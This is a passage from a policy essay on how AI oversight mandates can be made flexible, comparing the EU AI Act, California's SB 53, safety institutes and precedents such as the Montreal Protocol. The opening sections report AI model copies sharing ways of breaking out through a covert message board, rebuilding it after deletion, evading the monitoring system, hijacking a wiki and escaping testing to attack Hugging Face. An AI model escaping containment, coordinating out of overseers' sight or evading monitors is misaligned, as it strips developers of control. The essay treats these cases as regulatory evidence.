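Two OpenAI employees gave more details at a security conference in August, which *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, by Küsters for the German think tank CEP, summarises. Separate copies of the model had turned an internal tool for distributing software into a message board, where they shared ways of breaking out. OpenAI wiped the board and closed the weaknesses that had made it possible, but a copy that was still running rebuilt it within two days, and the sharing resumed. The monitoring system that should have caught this behaviour missed it. Staff learned of it after about two months, when unusually heavy traffic from the models caused an outage.

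OpenAI agents took over a disused German wiki in the spring and wrote about 18,000 posts there over two months, mostly messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered the incident, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) also lists escapes by Anthropic's and Meta's models and reports that Alabama has opened an investigation.

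These incidents are a hard test for a mandate because they happened before release, nobody was hurt, and the danger lay in how the companies ran their own systems.

#### The European Union

Küsters thinks the Hugging Face attack probably fell outside the Act's reporting rules. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market or goes into service. Developers of systemic-risk models already on the market must report serious incidents, but OpenAI has said that the model mainly responsible was a research model it never released.

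This is probably right, though less certain than it looks. The OECD's entry names GPT-5.6 Sol among the models involved. If OpenAI was already selling that model in Europe, the reporting duty applied to it, even though a different model did most of the damage. The exemption might also not apply if OpenAI's staff had been using the research model for their ordinary work. Pistillo considers such a model already in service, at least where the staff are in Europe, so a later test would not come before the model entered service.

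The exemption does not extend to tests in real-world conditions, but that exclusion is meant for planned trials outside the laboratory. OpenAI had planned a laboratory test, although the agents did reach the real world.

The European Union's AI Act gives the Commission another route. *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024) requires developers to assess risks that "may stem from the development" of such a model. Pistillo notes that the Code of Practice applies this duty to the model's whole life, including the time before release. The Commission can therefore ask how a company behaved while building a model it now sells, but it has much less power over a model the company never sells.

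In the wiki case, it is also unclear whether the agents' conduct had to be reported. The Code gives its signatories, which include OpenAI, five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The agents stole nothing from the wiki, and nobody has demonstrated any measurable harm, so according to TNW no reporting deadline clearly applies. OpenAI filed a report anyway. The Commission has confirmed receiving it but will not say when, and nobody has explained which duty it was meant to satisfy.

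The filing suggests that the Act can influence a company even where the company's duties are unclear. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and a company in doubt may prefer to report too much. But OpenAI can report only what it knows about, and in this case outsiders noticed before it did.

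#### The American states and the institutes

SB 53 applies earlier in a model's development than the AI Act. It covers a developer that has begun to train a sufficiently large model, whether or not anyone can buy the model. Pistillo points out that it also expressly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use. The law therefore addresses conduct like OpenAI's handling of an unreleased model.

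Its reporting duty is much narrower. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, which the Hugging Face attack did not. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count without any injury, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. OpenAI's test was designed to provoke hacking rather than escape, so a lawyer could argue either way about whether this exception applies. The reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI filed one.

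New York's law had not taken effect when the incidents happened. It closely follows California's, so it would probably raise the same doubts, though its deadline is shorter. The Illinois laws concern employers and therapists, so they do not apply to a hacking test.

The British and American institutes cannot require companies to report anything. But they can examine an unreleased model without a legal trigger if its developer agrees, so companies decide how much the institutes cover.

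#### Whether later drafters would have done better

California legislated two years after European negotiators settled the AI Act's rules for models, and its law explicitly covered internal use. This is some evidence that legislators learn by waiting. But the AI Act's drafters could have covered internal use without any delay. While the Act was still under negotiation, OpenAI published the fact that it had used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it in March 2023. California's law also has a gap, because it ties most reporting to physical injury.

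Product-safety rules are written as if danger begins when a product leaves the factory. That is roughly true of a toaster, but an AI agent with internet access can do harm during its first test. Küsters compares AI with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as scheduled ones. He wants the Commission to clarify, through the Code or guidance, how companies should report incidents that happen before release. This could settle doubtful cases such as the wiki fairly soon, but only legislators can change the exemption for testing, which is in the Act itself.

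Industry has not filled the gap. According to PYMNTS, OpenAI says companies have no established standard for disclosing such behaviour when it occurs in training, testing or use. OpenAI has promised to propose a framework, but one written by the company that had the accidents is a poor substitute for a regulator's.

### Two institutes with new names

The first AI safety institutes had the kind of mandate that critics of early regulation tend to prefer. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, from the AI policy research group IAPS, describes the British, American and Japanese institutes as technical government bodies with a clear focus on the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. They did research, helped develop standards, and worked with companies and other governments. Testing models was central to all this work. No statute specified which tests to use, so the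 institutes could change their methods as quickly as hiring allowed.

In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, 15 months after announcing it. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department turned its own institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, after 19 months. Both changes came after a different party took power.

The American institute has been renamed, but it still makes voluntary agreements with companies and tests whether models can help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. It now also assesses foreign models and defends American companies against regulation abroad. Wallsten, an economist at the Technology Policy Institute, writes that the institute was "dismantled and repurposed", that its mission went from safety to deregulation, and that the Commerce Secretary described the earlier mission as censorship. The new name and the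 Secretary's language did signal a different purpose, but "dismantled" is too strong a word for an institute that has kept this much of its work.

Wallsten thinks something similar happened to the British institute, but his evidence for this is weaker. The government announced that the institute would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or free speech. Someone who wants the state to prepare for engineered epidemics lost little from this change. The institute also kept its technical staff, and it was always much better funded than the American institute, with £100 million against $10 million.

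In both countries, the institutions largely kept their capacity, but their purpose changed because of politics rather than any discovery about AI. Under lock-in, the purpose would have stayed the same. Purpose is the part of a mandate that stays relevant longest, but if the Model Testing Office existed only by ministerial decision, its purpose would be the first thing an unfriendly government could change, for example by having staff test chatbots for patriotism.

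So far the AI Act has the opposite weakness of being hard to change. Nobody can redirect it with a press release, and its purpose of protecting health, safety and fundamental rights has survived a hostile political climate. For the same reason, officials cannot remove its exemption for testing.

### What three years can reveal

Wallsten warns that new government bodies are easy to shut down, but those that last long enough to become entrenched are nearly impossible to reform. This fits Pierson's account of path dependence. It also means an AI institution founded today has to survive its fragile early years before lock-in can become a problem, and all the evidence so far comes from those years.

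Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* (2026) that regulatory regimes are harder to change than people expect. The AI Act does not yet support this. Legislators amended it within two years of its entry into force, loosening it in some ways and tightening it in others. But they mostly changed dates, procedures and the division of work between authorities. The features that came from product safety, such as intended purpose and the moment of sale, look hard to change because so many other provisions depend on them.

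The state laws are harder to classify. They are short, so they contain fewer assumptions that could go wrong, but an agency can adjust very little in them. Unlike the AI Act, they could also be overridden by Congress before anyone learns whether California or New York would have kept them up to date.

These institutions have not yet started much of their work. The high-risk rules do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and the Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models is only a few months old. Companies have had little time to build their business around the rules and so gain a reason to defend them. A few years is also too short a time to expose a bad proxy. The American limit on computer exports was based on the same measure until 2006, but someone who examined it three years after 1992 could reasonably have called it flexible, because the government had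 already raised it.

Closing the AI Act's exemption for testing before release would be stronger evidence that the Act can be updated than the 2026 amendments are. Most of those amendments eased companies' obligations or banned products that few would defend. Closing the exemption would impose new duties on the largest AI developers, which benefit from it now and can afford to fight to keep it.

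## Mandates designed to change and how they have worked

The European Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold, but only legislators can remove the exemption for testing before release. The Act's drafters expected the threshold to go out of date but apparently did not expect the exemption to. Founders who want a flexible mandate also have to guess which parts will go out of date, because they must decide at the start which parts others may change later.

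They have several devices to choose from. In the founding law of the Model Testing Office, these would work as follows:

- A purpose-based duty states a result and leaves the means open. The law might tell companies to keep their models from helping people kill on a large scale, without naming a test. Methods can then change freely, while purpose, coverage and powers stay as the legislature wrote them.
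- A delegated definition lets an agency redefine a term or move a number. The Office could lower its own compute threshold, for example. This frees coverage, within whatever limits the law sets.
- A scheduled review requires somebody to examine the law at set intervals and report. It frees nothing by itself, since somebody else still has to act on the report.
- A sunset clause ends the law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. On that date everything is open to change, including whether the Office exists.
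- A sunrise clause delays a duty or power until some condition holds. The Office's power to forbid releases might begin only when it has twenty qualified testers. This frees the starting date but not the content.
- An if-then rule settles in advance what will follow from a later event. If a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, its developer must add certain protections before release. The burden on companies then varies with the evidence, but the trigger and the response stay fixed.

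Dickinson and Frazier recommend sunsets, sunrises and reviews. A sunset shifts the burden of proof to a rule's supporters, who must produce evidence that it works. They say a review should specify in advance who conducts it, what the reviewers measure and which findings lead to revision or repeal. Specifying those findings in advance would make the review an if-then rule.

If-then rules need protection because those they bind may drop them. Anthropic, for example, dropped its if-then promise about safeguards in February 2026. A statute would have been harder to drop, but also harder to correct if its trigger had been wrong.

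### How the Montreal Protocol gets stricter

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 has the best record of any flexible mandate. It protects the ozone layer from chemicals such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. According to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *Saving the Planet by Degrees* (2021), it at first required only a 50% cut in CFC production and a freeze on halons, used in fire extinguishers.

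A change to a treaty normally binds a country only after that country has ratified it. The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) has a faster procedure, called an adjustment, for chemicals already on its lists. The treaty's secretariat circulates a proposal at least six months before a meeting. The parties try to reach consensus, and if they fail they can adopt the proposal by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others. The adjustment normally binds every party, including any that voted against it, six months after the formal notice. For example, most of the adjustments the parties adopted on 7 December 1995 took effect on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996).

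The Montreal Protocol's original schedule would not have cut CFC consumption by 50% until the late 1990s. After two rounds of adjustments, developed countries had to stop consuming CFCs almost entirely from January 1996.

Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. The parties agreed to cut HFCs in the Kigali Amendment of October 2016. Ten years later, 176 of the 198 parties had ratified it, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. The slower procedure is easy to defend here, because the amendment gave an ozone treaty a second purpose that countries had not accepted when they joined.

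The parties can therefore change how strict the treaty is much faster than they can change what it covers. Parties to an AI treaty built this way could quickly tighten safeguards against listed dangers, but safeguards against an unlisted danger would have to wait for ratification. The ozone treaty still has such gaps. Campaigners at the parties' November 2026 meeting named nitrous oxide and some very short-lived chemicals as growing threats to the ozone layer, according to KBC's *Civil society calls for increased funding to implement Kigali Amendment*.

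Even so, countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). The adjustment procedure explains only part of this success. Companies found substitutes, and a fund helped developing countries pay for them. Scientists could also calculate how much ozone a kilogram of each chemical destroys, so the parties knew what they would gain from a tighter limit. The parties can check countries' reports against measurements of the air, which is how they know that reported emissions of one gas, HFC-23, are wrong. An AI treaty could copy the voting rules but would lack most of these advantages.

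### How controls on recombinant DNA were relaxed

The United States gradually loosened its controls on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. In 1974 scientists who feared they might create a new disease asked their colleagues to postpone some experiments. The National Institutes of Health, which funds much of American medical research, set up a Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee that year and issued guidelines in June 1976. These assigned each kind of experiment a level of containment and prohibited some, including the deliberate release of altered organisms.

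The guidelines were a condition of NIH funding, not a statute. When an American researcher tried gene transfer on patients in Italy and Israel in 1980, his punishment was a formal censure and the loss of NIH funding, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Appendix B* (2014).

In principle, the NIH could have changed its recombinant DNA guidelines at any time. But the 1976 version had no clear procedure for revision, so a proposal to relax a rule could look like a proposal to break it. The first big revision took until December 1978. Donald Fredrickson, then the NIH's director, recalls the "long struggle" in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*.

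After that, the NIH revised the guidelines about every three months. It also paid for experiments on the risks. In one, researchers put the DNA of a mouse virus into laboratory bacteria and found that the bacteria were far less infectious to mice than the virus. By the early 1980s the NIH had relaxed most of the controls, and it began to consider releases of altered organisms case by case.

This is good evidence that a regulator can avoid the ratchet, but conditions were favourable. The scientists bound by the guidelines wanted looser rules, and the agency in charge existed to promote their research. No epidemic or accident had frightened the public. If an AI regulator relaxed its rules in the same circumstances, it might be learning from evidence or giving in to the industry, and outsiders would need to see the experiments to tell which.

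The committee later reviewed gene therapy, in which doctors put new genes into patients. In 1994 the NIH introduced a faster review for kinds of trial that the committee had routinely examined and found to pose no significant risk (Federal Register, 1996). The NIH then left approval to the Food and Drug Administration and kept the committee as an adviser. In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old patient, died in a trial that used an altered virus. The NIH found that researchers in similar trials had properly reported only 39 of 691 serious adverse events. The looser reviews may not have caused this, but a regulator that relaxes its rules as evidence comes in needs researchers to report that evidence.

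The guidelines' coverage was much less flexible than their methods. Companies without NIH funding followed them only voluntarily, and bills to extend them to industry failed in Congress. Morgan reported in *Biotech Panel Wrestles With Oversight Role* that the technology eventually expanded beyond the committee's charter and other agencies became involved.

### Embryos that Parliament had not imagined

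Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 created an authority to license fertility clinics and embryo research, twelve years after the first birth by in vitro fertilisation. It defined an embryo as a live human embryo "where fertilisation is complete". It also banned the one cloning method its drafters had in mind, replacing the nucleus of a cell taken from an embryo.

In 1997 scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned by putting the nucleus of an adult cell into an emptied egg. The method involved no fertilisation and no earlier embryo, so on a literal reading the Act would not have covered a human embryo made the same way. An anti-abortion group took the question to court, and in November 2001 a judge agreed with the literal reading. Within three weeks, Parliament banned the birth of cloned babies. Higher courts reversed the decision. In 2003 the House of Lords,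 then Britain's highest court, held that Parliament had meant to protect all live human embryos outside the body and had mentioned fertilisation only because it knew of no other way to make one. The authority licensed its first cloning research in 2004.

The Act's definition was too narrow, but its purpose was clear and the judges were willing to rely on that purpose. Founders cannot count on judges to do this, since the American judges in the Rio case read their statute literally.

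Mitochondrial donation is meant to stop women from passing on faulty mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, through their eggs. Doctors can move the parents' nuclear DNA into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria, but the law did not let them implant the result. In 2008 Parliament gave ministers the power to allow this by regulation, but only to prevent serious mitochondrial disease. The authority organised several scientific reviews and a public consultation, and the House of Commons approved the regulations in February 2015 by 382 votes to 128. The authority licensed a clinic in Newcastle in 2017, and in July 2025 the clinic reported eight births.

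The process was slow, but the technique was not ready in 2008, and the delay gave people time to find out whether it was safe enough to try. The power was also narrow, so ministers could not use it to approve other kinds of genetic change. An AI testing office could rarely wait seven years, because the models it was studying would be obsolete long before the vote.

The 1990 Act also forbids researchers to keep an embryo alive for more than 14 days. In 1990 nobody could come close to that, but in 2016 scientists reached 13 days, and the limit began to prevent research some of them wanted to do. The authority has since supported an extension to 28 days, but only Parliament can change the limit. People who see it as a moral boundary welcome Parliament's control, because they never meant the limit to depend on what laboratories can do.

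### Laws that expire and laws that wait

In 2006 Congress told the Department of Homeland Security to protect chemical plants from terrorists. About 3,200 high-risk plants eventually needed security plans. The duty was defined by its purpose, and the department could not reject a plan just because it lacked a particular measure, such as a fence. The law also had an expiry date, which Congress extended several times.

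In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 for another extension. The Senate was about to leave for the summer and could pass the bill in time only if no senator objected. Rand Paul objected because he wanted Congress to examine whether federal programmes duplicated one another, and the law lapsed on 28 July. The department could no longer require inspections or check people with access to the plants against a list of suspected terrorists. Two years later Congress still had not revived the programme, though almost nobody there had voted to end it. No attack is known to have followed, so the harm may have been small.

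The simplified model of lawmaking used earlier helps explain this. The House, the Senate and the President prefer strictness levels of 2, 4 and 8, and the President's veto protects a law that has drifted to 7. Under a sunset clause, if the three fail to agree, there is no law, which counts as a strictness of 0. The House will now accept any law milder than 4, since that is closer to 2 than 0 is. The President prefers a law just under 4 to no law, and so signs it. The sunset clause ends the lock-in, but it gives the most bargaining power to whoever wants the least regulation. If any of the three would be happy with 0, the law expires without a replacement.

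Sunset clauses work better when everyone loses from a lapse. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that fund the Food and Drug Administration staff who review their products. The authority to collect these fees expires every five years, and Congress has renewed it each time, often with changes to how the reviews work. The companies want fast reviews and the agency wants the money. AI developers would have a similar reason to want the Model Testing Office renewed only if they needed its approval to sell their products.

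A sunrise clause, which delays the start of a legal provision until a condition is met, has a similar weakness. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate the most capable models before release, but only once it has enough expertise and capacity. The Center could recommend safeguards but not block a release. If it missed an evaluation deadline for lack of staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty.

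OpenAI has a fair point that a duty to submit to an incompetent evaluator helps nobody. But under this plan, someone who dislikes evaluations could prevent or delay them without repealing them, just by keeping the budget small. OpenAI also has an obvious interest in what happens when an evaluation is late.

A law can instead set a default that restricts companies if the agency fails to act. In 1984 Congress told the EPA to write treatment standards for hazardous waste, and barred untreated waste from landfills entirely if the agency missed its final deadline in May 1990. The companies that produced the waste therefore needed the standards, and the agency finished them. A similar default for AI would block a model's release until the Office had examined it. Companies would then have good reason to lobby for a larger budget for the Office, but a mistake in the founding law would also cost them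 much more.

### Reviews that change little

A failed mandatory review does less harm than a failed sunset, but a review can easily do nothing. Dickinson and Frazier warn that a badly designed one becomes "mere bureaucratic pageantry". In 2007, GAO studied how nine federal agencies reviewed their existing rules and found that reviews required by law most often led to no change, while voluntary reviews led to changes more often. Agencies presumably choose to review rules they already suspect are faulty, so the comparison makes mandatory reviews look somewhat worse than they are.

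The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to review its national air quality standards every five years, but the standard for lead stayed the same from 1978 to 2008, while evidence accumulated that much smaller amounts harm children's brains. The EPA cut the limit by 90% only after a campaign group sued it for missing its deadlines. The duty to review was useful in the end because outsiders could enforce it in court, which they cannot do when an agency only has to send a report to the legislature.

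### Who can update the AI laws

The EU's AI Act allows the Commission to change the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, a regulation that it adopts after consulting national experts. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, then each have three months to object, and can extend this by another three. If neither objects, the change becomes law. The Commission's power to make these changes lasts for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. Either can revoke it at any time.

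The Commission can use the same procedure to add high-risk uses of AI, but only within the eight areas that legislators listed, such as education and employment. For example, it could add a new kind of hiring software but not an agent that designs experiments for a biology laboratory, because scientific research is not one of the eight. It also cannot change the Act's definition of an AI system or add to its list of banned practices. It must review the lists regularly and recommend changes to legislators.

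The Commission does not appear to have changed the threshold by the end of November 2026. This may be sensible, because lowering it is less urgent when the Commission can designate models individually, and raising it would release some companies from their duties just as the Commission gains experience supervising them. Still, legislators have so far changed the Act more through ordinary amendments than the Commission has through the powers meant for updating it.

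California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to assess each year whether the law's definitions of a frontier model and a large developer still fit the technology, and to recommend changes. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, so the legislature has not yet had the chance to act on any, and it is free to ignore them. The vetoed SB 1047 was more flexible, since it would have let a state agency reset its compute threshold by regulation from 2027.

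SB 53 delegates one decision to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which can let developers report incidents under a federal rule instead if it finds that rule at least as strict. The law also has a small sunrise clause that delays work on a public computing cluster until the legislature funds it. Neither provision would help if the 10^26 threshold no longer identified dangerous models.

### What flexibility costs

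Companies find it harder to plan under rules that can change. A model might be below the threshold when a developer starts training it but above a new, lower one by the time training ends. Advance notice removes much of this problem, and the six months' notice under the Montreal Protocol would cover many training runs. Even a rigid text does not guarantee stability, since the FCC reversed itself on broadband four times while the wording of the Communications Act stayed the same.

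Flexible mandates also give lobbyists more chances to influence the rules. A statute requires one big fight, while a flexible mandate may require one every year, and companies can afford to take part in all of them. The Montreal Protocol is an example. It banned methyl bromide, a pesticide, in developed countries from 2005, but let the parties agree on exemptions for critical uses. The United States asked for about 10,000 metric tons and got 8,942, most of which could come from new production or imports. According to the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), the country's existing stockpile was apparently at least as large as the whole exemption. Congress had already sided with the pesticide's users in 1998, when it barred the EPA from phasing it out faster than the treaty then required.

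The best defence of the exemptions is that the United States might not have accepted the ban without them. They also shrank over time, and the last American one was for 2016. A rigid rule would still have drawn lobbyists, who would have concentrated on the founding law, written when legislators knew least about the substitutes.

Flexibility also makes it easier for politicians to redirect an institution, as they did with the British and American AI safety institutes. The Regulatory Review reported that when the Commission announced it would reopen the AI Act, civil society groups feared losing hard-won protections, and commentators saw American pressure behind the decision. However, an institution can have flexible methods and a fixed purpose. A legislature could write the Model Testing Office's purpose into a statute and let its staff change the tests every month. A hostile government could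 still appoint a director who chose easy tests, so the Office would also need to publish its methods and results.

Courts may not enforce decisions made under a flexible mandate. In the methyl bromide case, environmentalists argued that the EPA had ignored conditions that the parties to the Montreal Protocol had agreed on at their meetings. The D.C. Circuit held that these agreements were not law in the United States. Treating them as law would mean that Congress had either handed lawmaking to an international body or let it amend a treaty without the Senate, and the judges doubted that the Constitution allows either. Adjustments to the Protocol were legally safer because Congress had expressly included them when it wrote the Protocol into the Clean Air Act.

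An AI treaty would face the same difficulty if its members tried to update it by informal decisions. Domestic agencies have somewhat more room to adapt. In 2025 the Supreme Court voted 6–3 to uphold a broad delegation to the FCC to raise money for telephone and internet subsidies. Clear wording about what an agency may change, and by what standard, is the best protection available, though it forces legislators to settle questions they may want to avoid.

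The objection about democracy is harder to answer. People elect legislators but not the staff who would decide which AI models a company may release. The European and British procedures keep elected politicians involved without making them write the details. The UK Parliament voted on mitochondrial donation after experts had done the preparatory work, and either of the EU's two legislative institutions can block a delegated act on its own.

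The US Congress cannot copy the European version. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that one chamber may not cancel an agency's decision, so Congress can overturn a decision only by passing a law, which the President can veto. Congress could instead require that both chambers and the President approve any major change the Office makes. That would restore democratic control, but it would also let everyone who can block a new statute block these changes.

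## Building capacity first and writing the rules later

Even a flexible mandate needs a first version, which its founders have to write from what they know at the time. A government could put off most of that work. It could hire experts, build a laboratory and collect information from AI companies now, and write the rules once it understands the danger better. Winter and Bullock develop this idea most fully in their April 2026 essay, *Radical Optionality*.

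### What radical optionality involves

Their argument has four assumptions:

- Within ten years, AI may change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
- Nobody knows what such AI will be able to do, what risks it will bring or how best to govern it.
- A technology this powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will eventually need some government oversight.
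- Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight, so they cannot wait until the technology exists.

Winter and Bullock do not try to prove that AI could change the world so soon. They defend the need for oversight by pointing out that even people who dislike regulation would hardly let private citizens buy nuclear weapons. They argue that anyone who accepts all four assumptions should want governments to avoid heavy rules for now and prepare to write good ones later.

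Much of the preparation is gathering information. Under President Biden, the Commerce Department proposed that developers of the most advanced models report their safety test results and how they protect the models from theft. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have sent the department one email every few months. The companies asked for changes to the details but did not object to the idea. The department dropped the proposal after President Trump revoked the order behind it. Winter and Bullock want a similar reporting requirement, followed by independent audits of whether companies' safety plans are adequate and whether the companies follow them. They also support a bill to protect employees who warn a federal agency of a serious danger, even if nobody has broken a law.

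Proponents of building capacity first would have governments test models, share the results with allies, and hire more experts than today's rules require, with a reserve of outside specialists for emergencies. Agencies, rather than legislators, would define which models the rules cover. *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality* (Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock, 2026) discusses what can happen when a government writes strict rules without the expertise to enforce them.

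Winter and Bullock think governments should spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on this. They reason that the stakes are so high that even a measure with a 95% chance of achieving nothing would be worth taking. This is convincing for modest sums. A testing centre that costs $100 million a year and has a one-in-twenty chance of preventing a disaster that year breaks even if the disaster would cost $2 billion, and a serious epidemic would cost far more. But good testers and legislators' attention are scarce whatever the budget, so a government still has to choose among measures.

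The sums under discussion are small. In *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, Watney, who heads public policy at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, estimates that an American testing centre able to carry out the Trump administration's AI plans would cost about $84 million a year.

### Tools that a government might use too soon

Critics worry that a regulator with new tools will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock answer that reporting, testing and hiring are hard to abuse, and that elected politicians should provide oversight. They deliberately left out wider emergency powers, which a government could use against its opponents. In their view, the US government already appeared to be misusing such powers to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation with the Department of War.

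Clark, in *Import AI 456*, supports all of Winter and Bullock's recommendations but warns that a determined government can make a power more forceful than its drafters imagined. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he has an interest in the matter, but the history of the Commerce Department's rule supports him. The Biden administration based that rule on the Defense Production Act, and some conservatives objected. So even a duty to send a few emails depended on stretching the emergency law that Winter and Bullock do not want to expand.

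Another objection is that private bodies could oversee AI more nimbly than any government. Winter and Bullock reply that the main proposals for private regulators still need a competent public office to license them and remove the bad ones. Bullock (2026) adds that companies may benefit from a capable government. If the public suddenly demands regulation, officials who understand the technology can write narrow rules instead of the clumsy ones that unprepared officials might write.

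Winter and Bullock concede that some safety measures slow innovation, but say that theirs would have no significant effect on it. They may be right about the paperwork, but it is less clear that companies' plans would be largely unaffected, because companies would know that the government was preparing to regulate without knowing what the rules would be.

### The value of deciding later

An option is the right to do something later without a duty to do it. Suppose a hotel costs 100 to build. There is an even chance that a railway will open nearby next year. If it does, the hotel will be worth 180, and if not, it will be worth 40. An owner who builds now makes 10 on average. An owner who waits will build only if the railway opens, and so makes 80 half the time, or 40 on average. Being able to wait is therefore worth 30, and economists call this amount the option value.

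Waiting has this value because the owner cannot reverse the decision to build the hotel. If the owner could always sell it for the full 100, building now would also earn 40 on average, and waiting would gain nothing.

In *The Value of Waiting*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, Rinehart (2025) applies this reasoning to AI bills. A legislature that acts now gives up the chance to act later with more knowledge, so a new law has to be good enough to make up for that loss. The harder the law is to change, the greater the loss. Rinehart thinks governments can wait because they already have consumer protection law, product recalls and the courts.

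The hotel example so far leaves out lead time. Suppose the hotel takes two years to build, and a rival will take all the guests unless it opens within a year of the railway. An owner who waits is then too late and earns nothing. But an owner who spends 20 on foundations this year can finish in time by spending another 80. He makes a profit of 80 if the railway opens and loses 20 if it does not. His average profit is 30, compared with 10 for building the whole hotel at once.

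Supporters of building capacity first think a government can lay foundations in the same way. Rinehart himself writes that for existential risks "detection is more important than prevention", and a government cannot detect a dangerous model without people who can test one. His argument is therefore much stronger against early rules than against an early laboratory.

### A model with illustrative numbers

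The same comparison is possible for the Model Testing Office. The numbers below are invented and only illustrate what the choice depends on.

In this example, dangerous capabilities appear in year 3, and everyone understands them from then on. The Office takes four years to set up. Harm is 10 units a year without a working Office, 6 units a year if the Office's mandate fits badly, and zero if it fits well. A full mandate written today has a 0.5 chance of fitting badly. If it does, the legislature needs *k* years from year 3 to amend it.

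If the legislature waits until year 3 to write the mandate, the mandate fits, but the Office doesn't open until year 7. Four years without oversight cause a loss of 40.

If the legislature writes a full mandate now, the Office opens in year 4, after a year in which the harm is 10. From then on the expected harm is 3 a year, half of 6, until the amendment takes effect *k* − 1 years later. The total is 10 + 3(*k* − 1). If amending takes six years (*k* = 6), the total is 25. The early mandate does worse than waiting only if amending takes more than 11 years.

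The legislature could also start building now and write the mandate in year 3. Let *s* be the share of the four-year build that suits any mandate and that the staff can finish by year 3. The rest takes another 4(1 − *s*) years, so the total loss is 40(1 − *s*) in harm plus the budget for the early work.

| Strategy | Expected harm | If *k* = 6 and *s* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Wait until year 3 | 40 | 40 |
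| Full mandate now | 10 + 3(*k* − 1) | 25 |
| Capacity first | 40(1 − *s*) | 10, plus the budget |

Excluding its budget, building capacity first beats a full mandate at *k* = 6 if *s* exceeds 0.375. The budget matters mainly when comparing capacity first with waiting, since a full mandate would need staff and laboratories just as early. But if the legislature could amend a bad mandate within a year, the full mandate would cost only 10. Building capacity first could then at best match it, because three years of work at a steady pace would complete at most three-quarters of a four-year build.

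Capacity first looks better than it should because the legislature is assumed to write a new mandate instantly in year 3 but to take six years to amend a bad one, although much the same people could block both. The European Union, for example, took much longer to pass its AI Act than to amend it. Each year of delay in writing the new mandate adds 10 to the harm. With *s* at 0.75, an 18-month delay eliminates the advantage over a full mandate at *k* = 6. The same delay would also hold up a legislature that had built nothing, so capacity first keeps its advantage over waiting.

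The model also favours the full mandate by leaving out two things. First, a bad mandate could do more harm than none by giving people false confidence. If the harm under a bad mandate were 12 a year instead of 6, the total harm with a full mandate at *k* = 6 would be 40, the same as with waiting. Second, early rules cost companies and their customers money before any danger appears.

In practice, knowledge also builds gradually, and some of it comes from the testers. An Office with good staff might recognise the danger a year before anyone else, which would make early capacity worth more than it is in the model. But the dangerous capabilities may never arrive, and then the government will have wasted the money.

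### Whether capacity fits any mandate

The share *s* is hard to estimate. Vetted staff, a secure building and a safe way to receive companies' secrets would be useful under almost any mandate, unlike a list of questions for chatbots. Skills also seem to stay useful for longer than tests. METR has had to replace or extend its tasks since March 2025, but it has done this as the same organisation.

An institution's expertise can also fail to match the risks it oversees. AIG's federal supervisor, for example, knew about home loans, but the danger lay in derivatives. If the Model Testing Office hires twenty biologists and two computer security specialists, it is betting that biological dangers will come before cyber ones, even though no statute mentions either.

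Expert opinion can also reverse within a few years. Watney recalls that two or three years ago, the consensus in AI safety was to include the field's own research in training data, so that models would learn what people wanted from them. The emerging view is to leave it out, because the same research can teach models to evade safeguards. An Office that had hired leading experts in 2023 would probably have adopted the earlier view. Its staff could have revised that view without a new law, but only if they followed the evidence and had not built their procedures around the old advice.

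Relationships with companies also shape how an institution sees the risk. A tester without legal powers sees only the models that companies choose to show it, so it gets better at finding the dangers in those models. Watney wants engineers to move between AI companies and government, and Winter and Bullock want a reserve of private-sector experts. Both plans would bring in knowledge that governments lack, but also the companies' ideas about which risks are serious.

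Reporting duties are also not purely a matter of capacity, because somebody has to decide which companies must report and what they must report. That decision amounts to a small mandate with its own coverage and powers.

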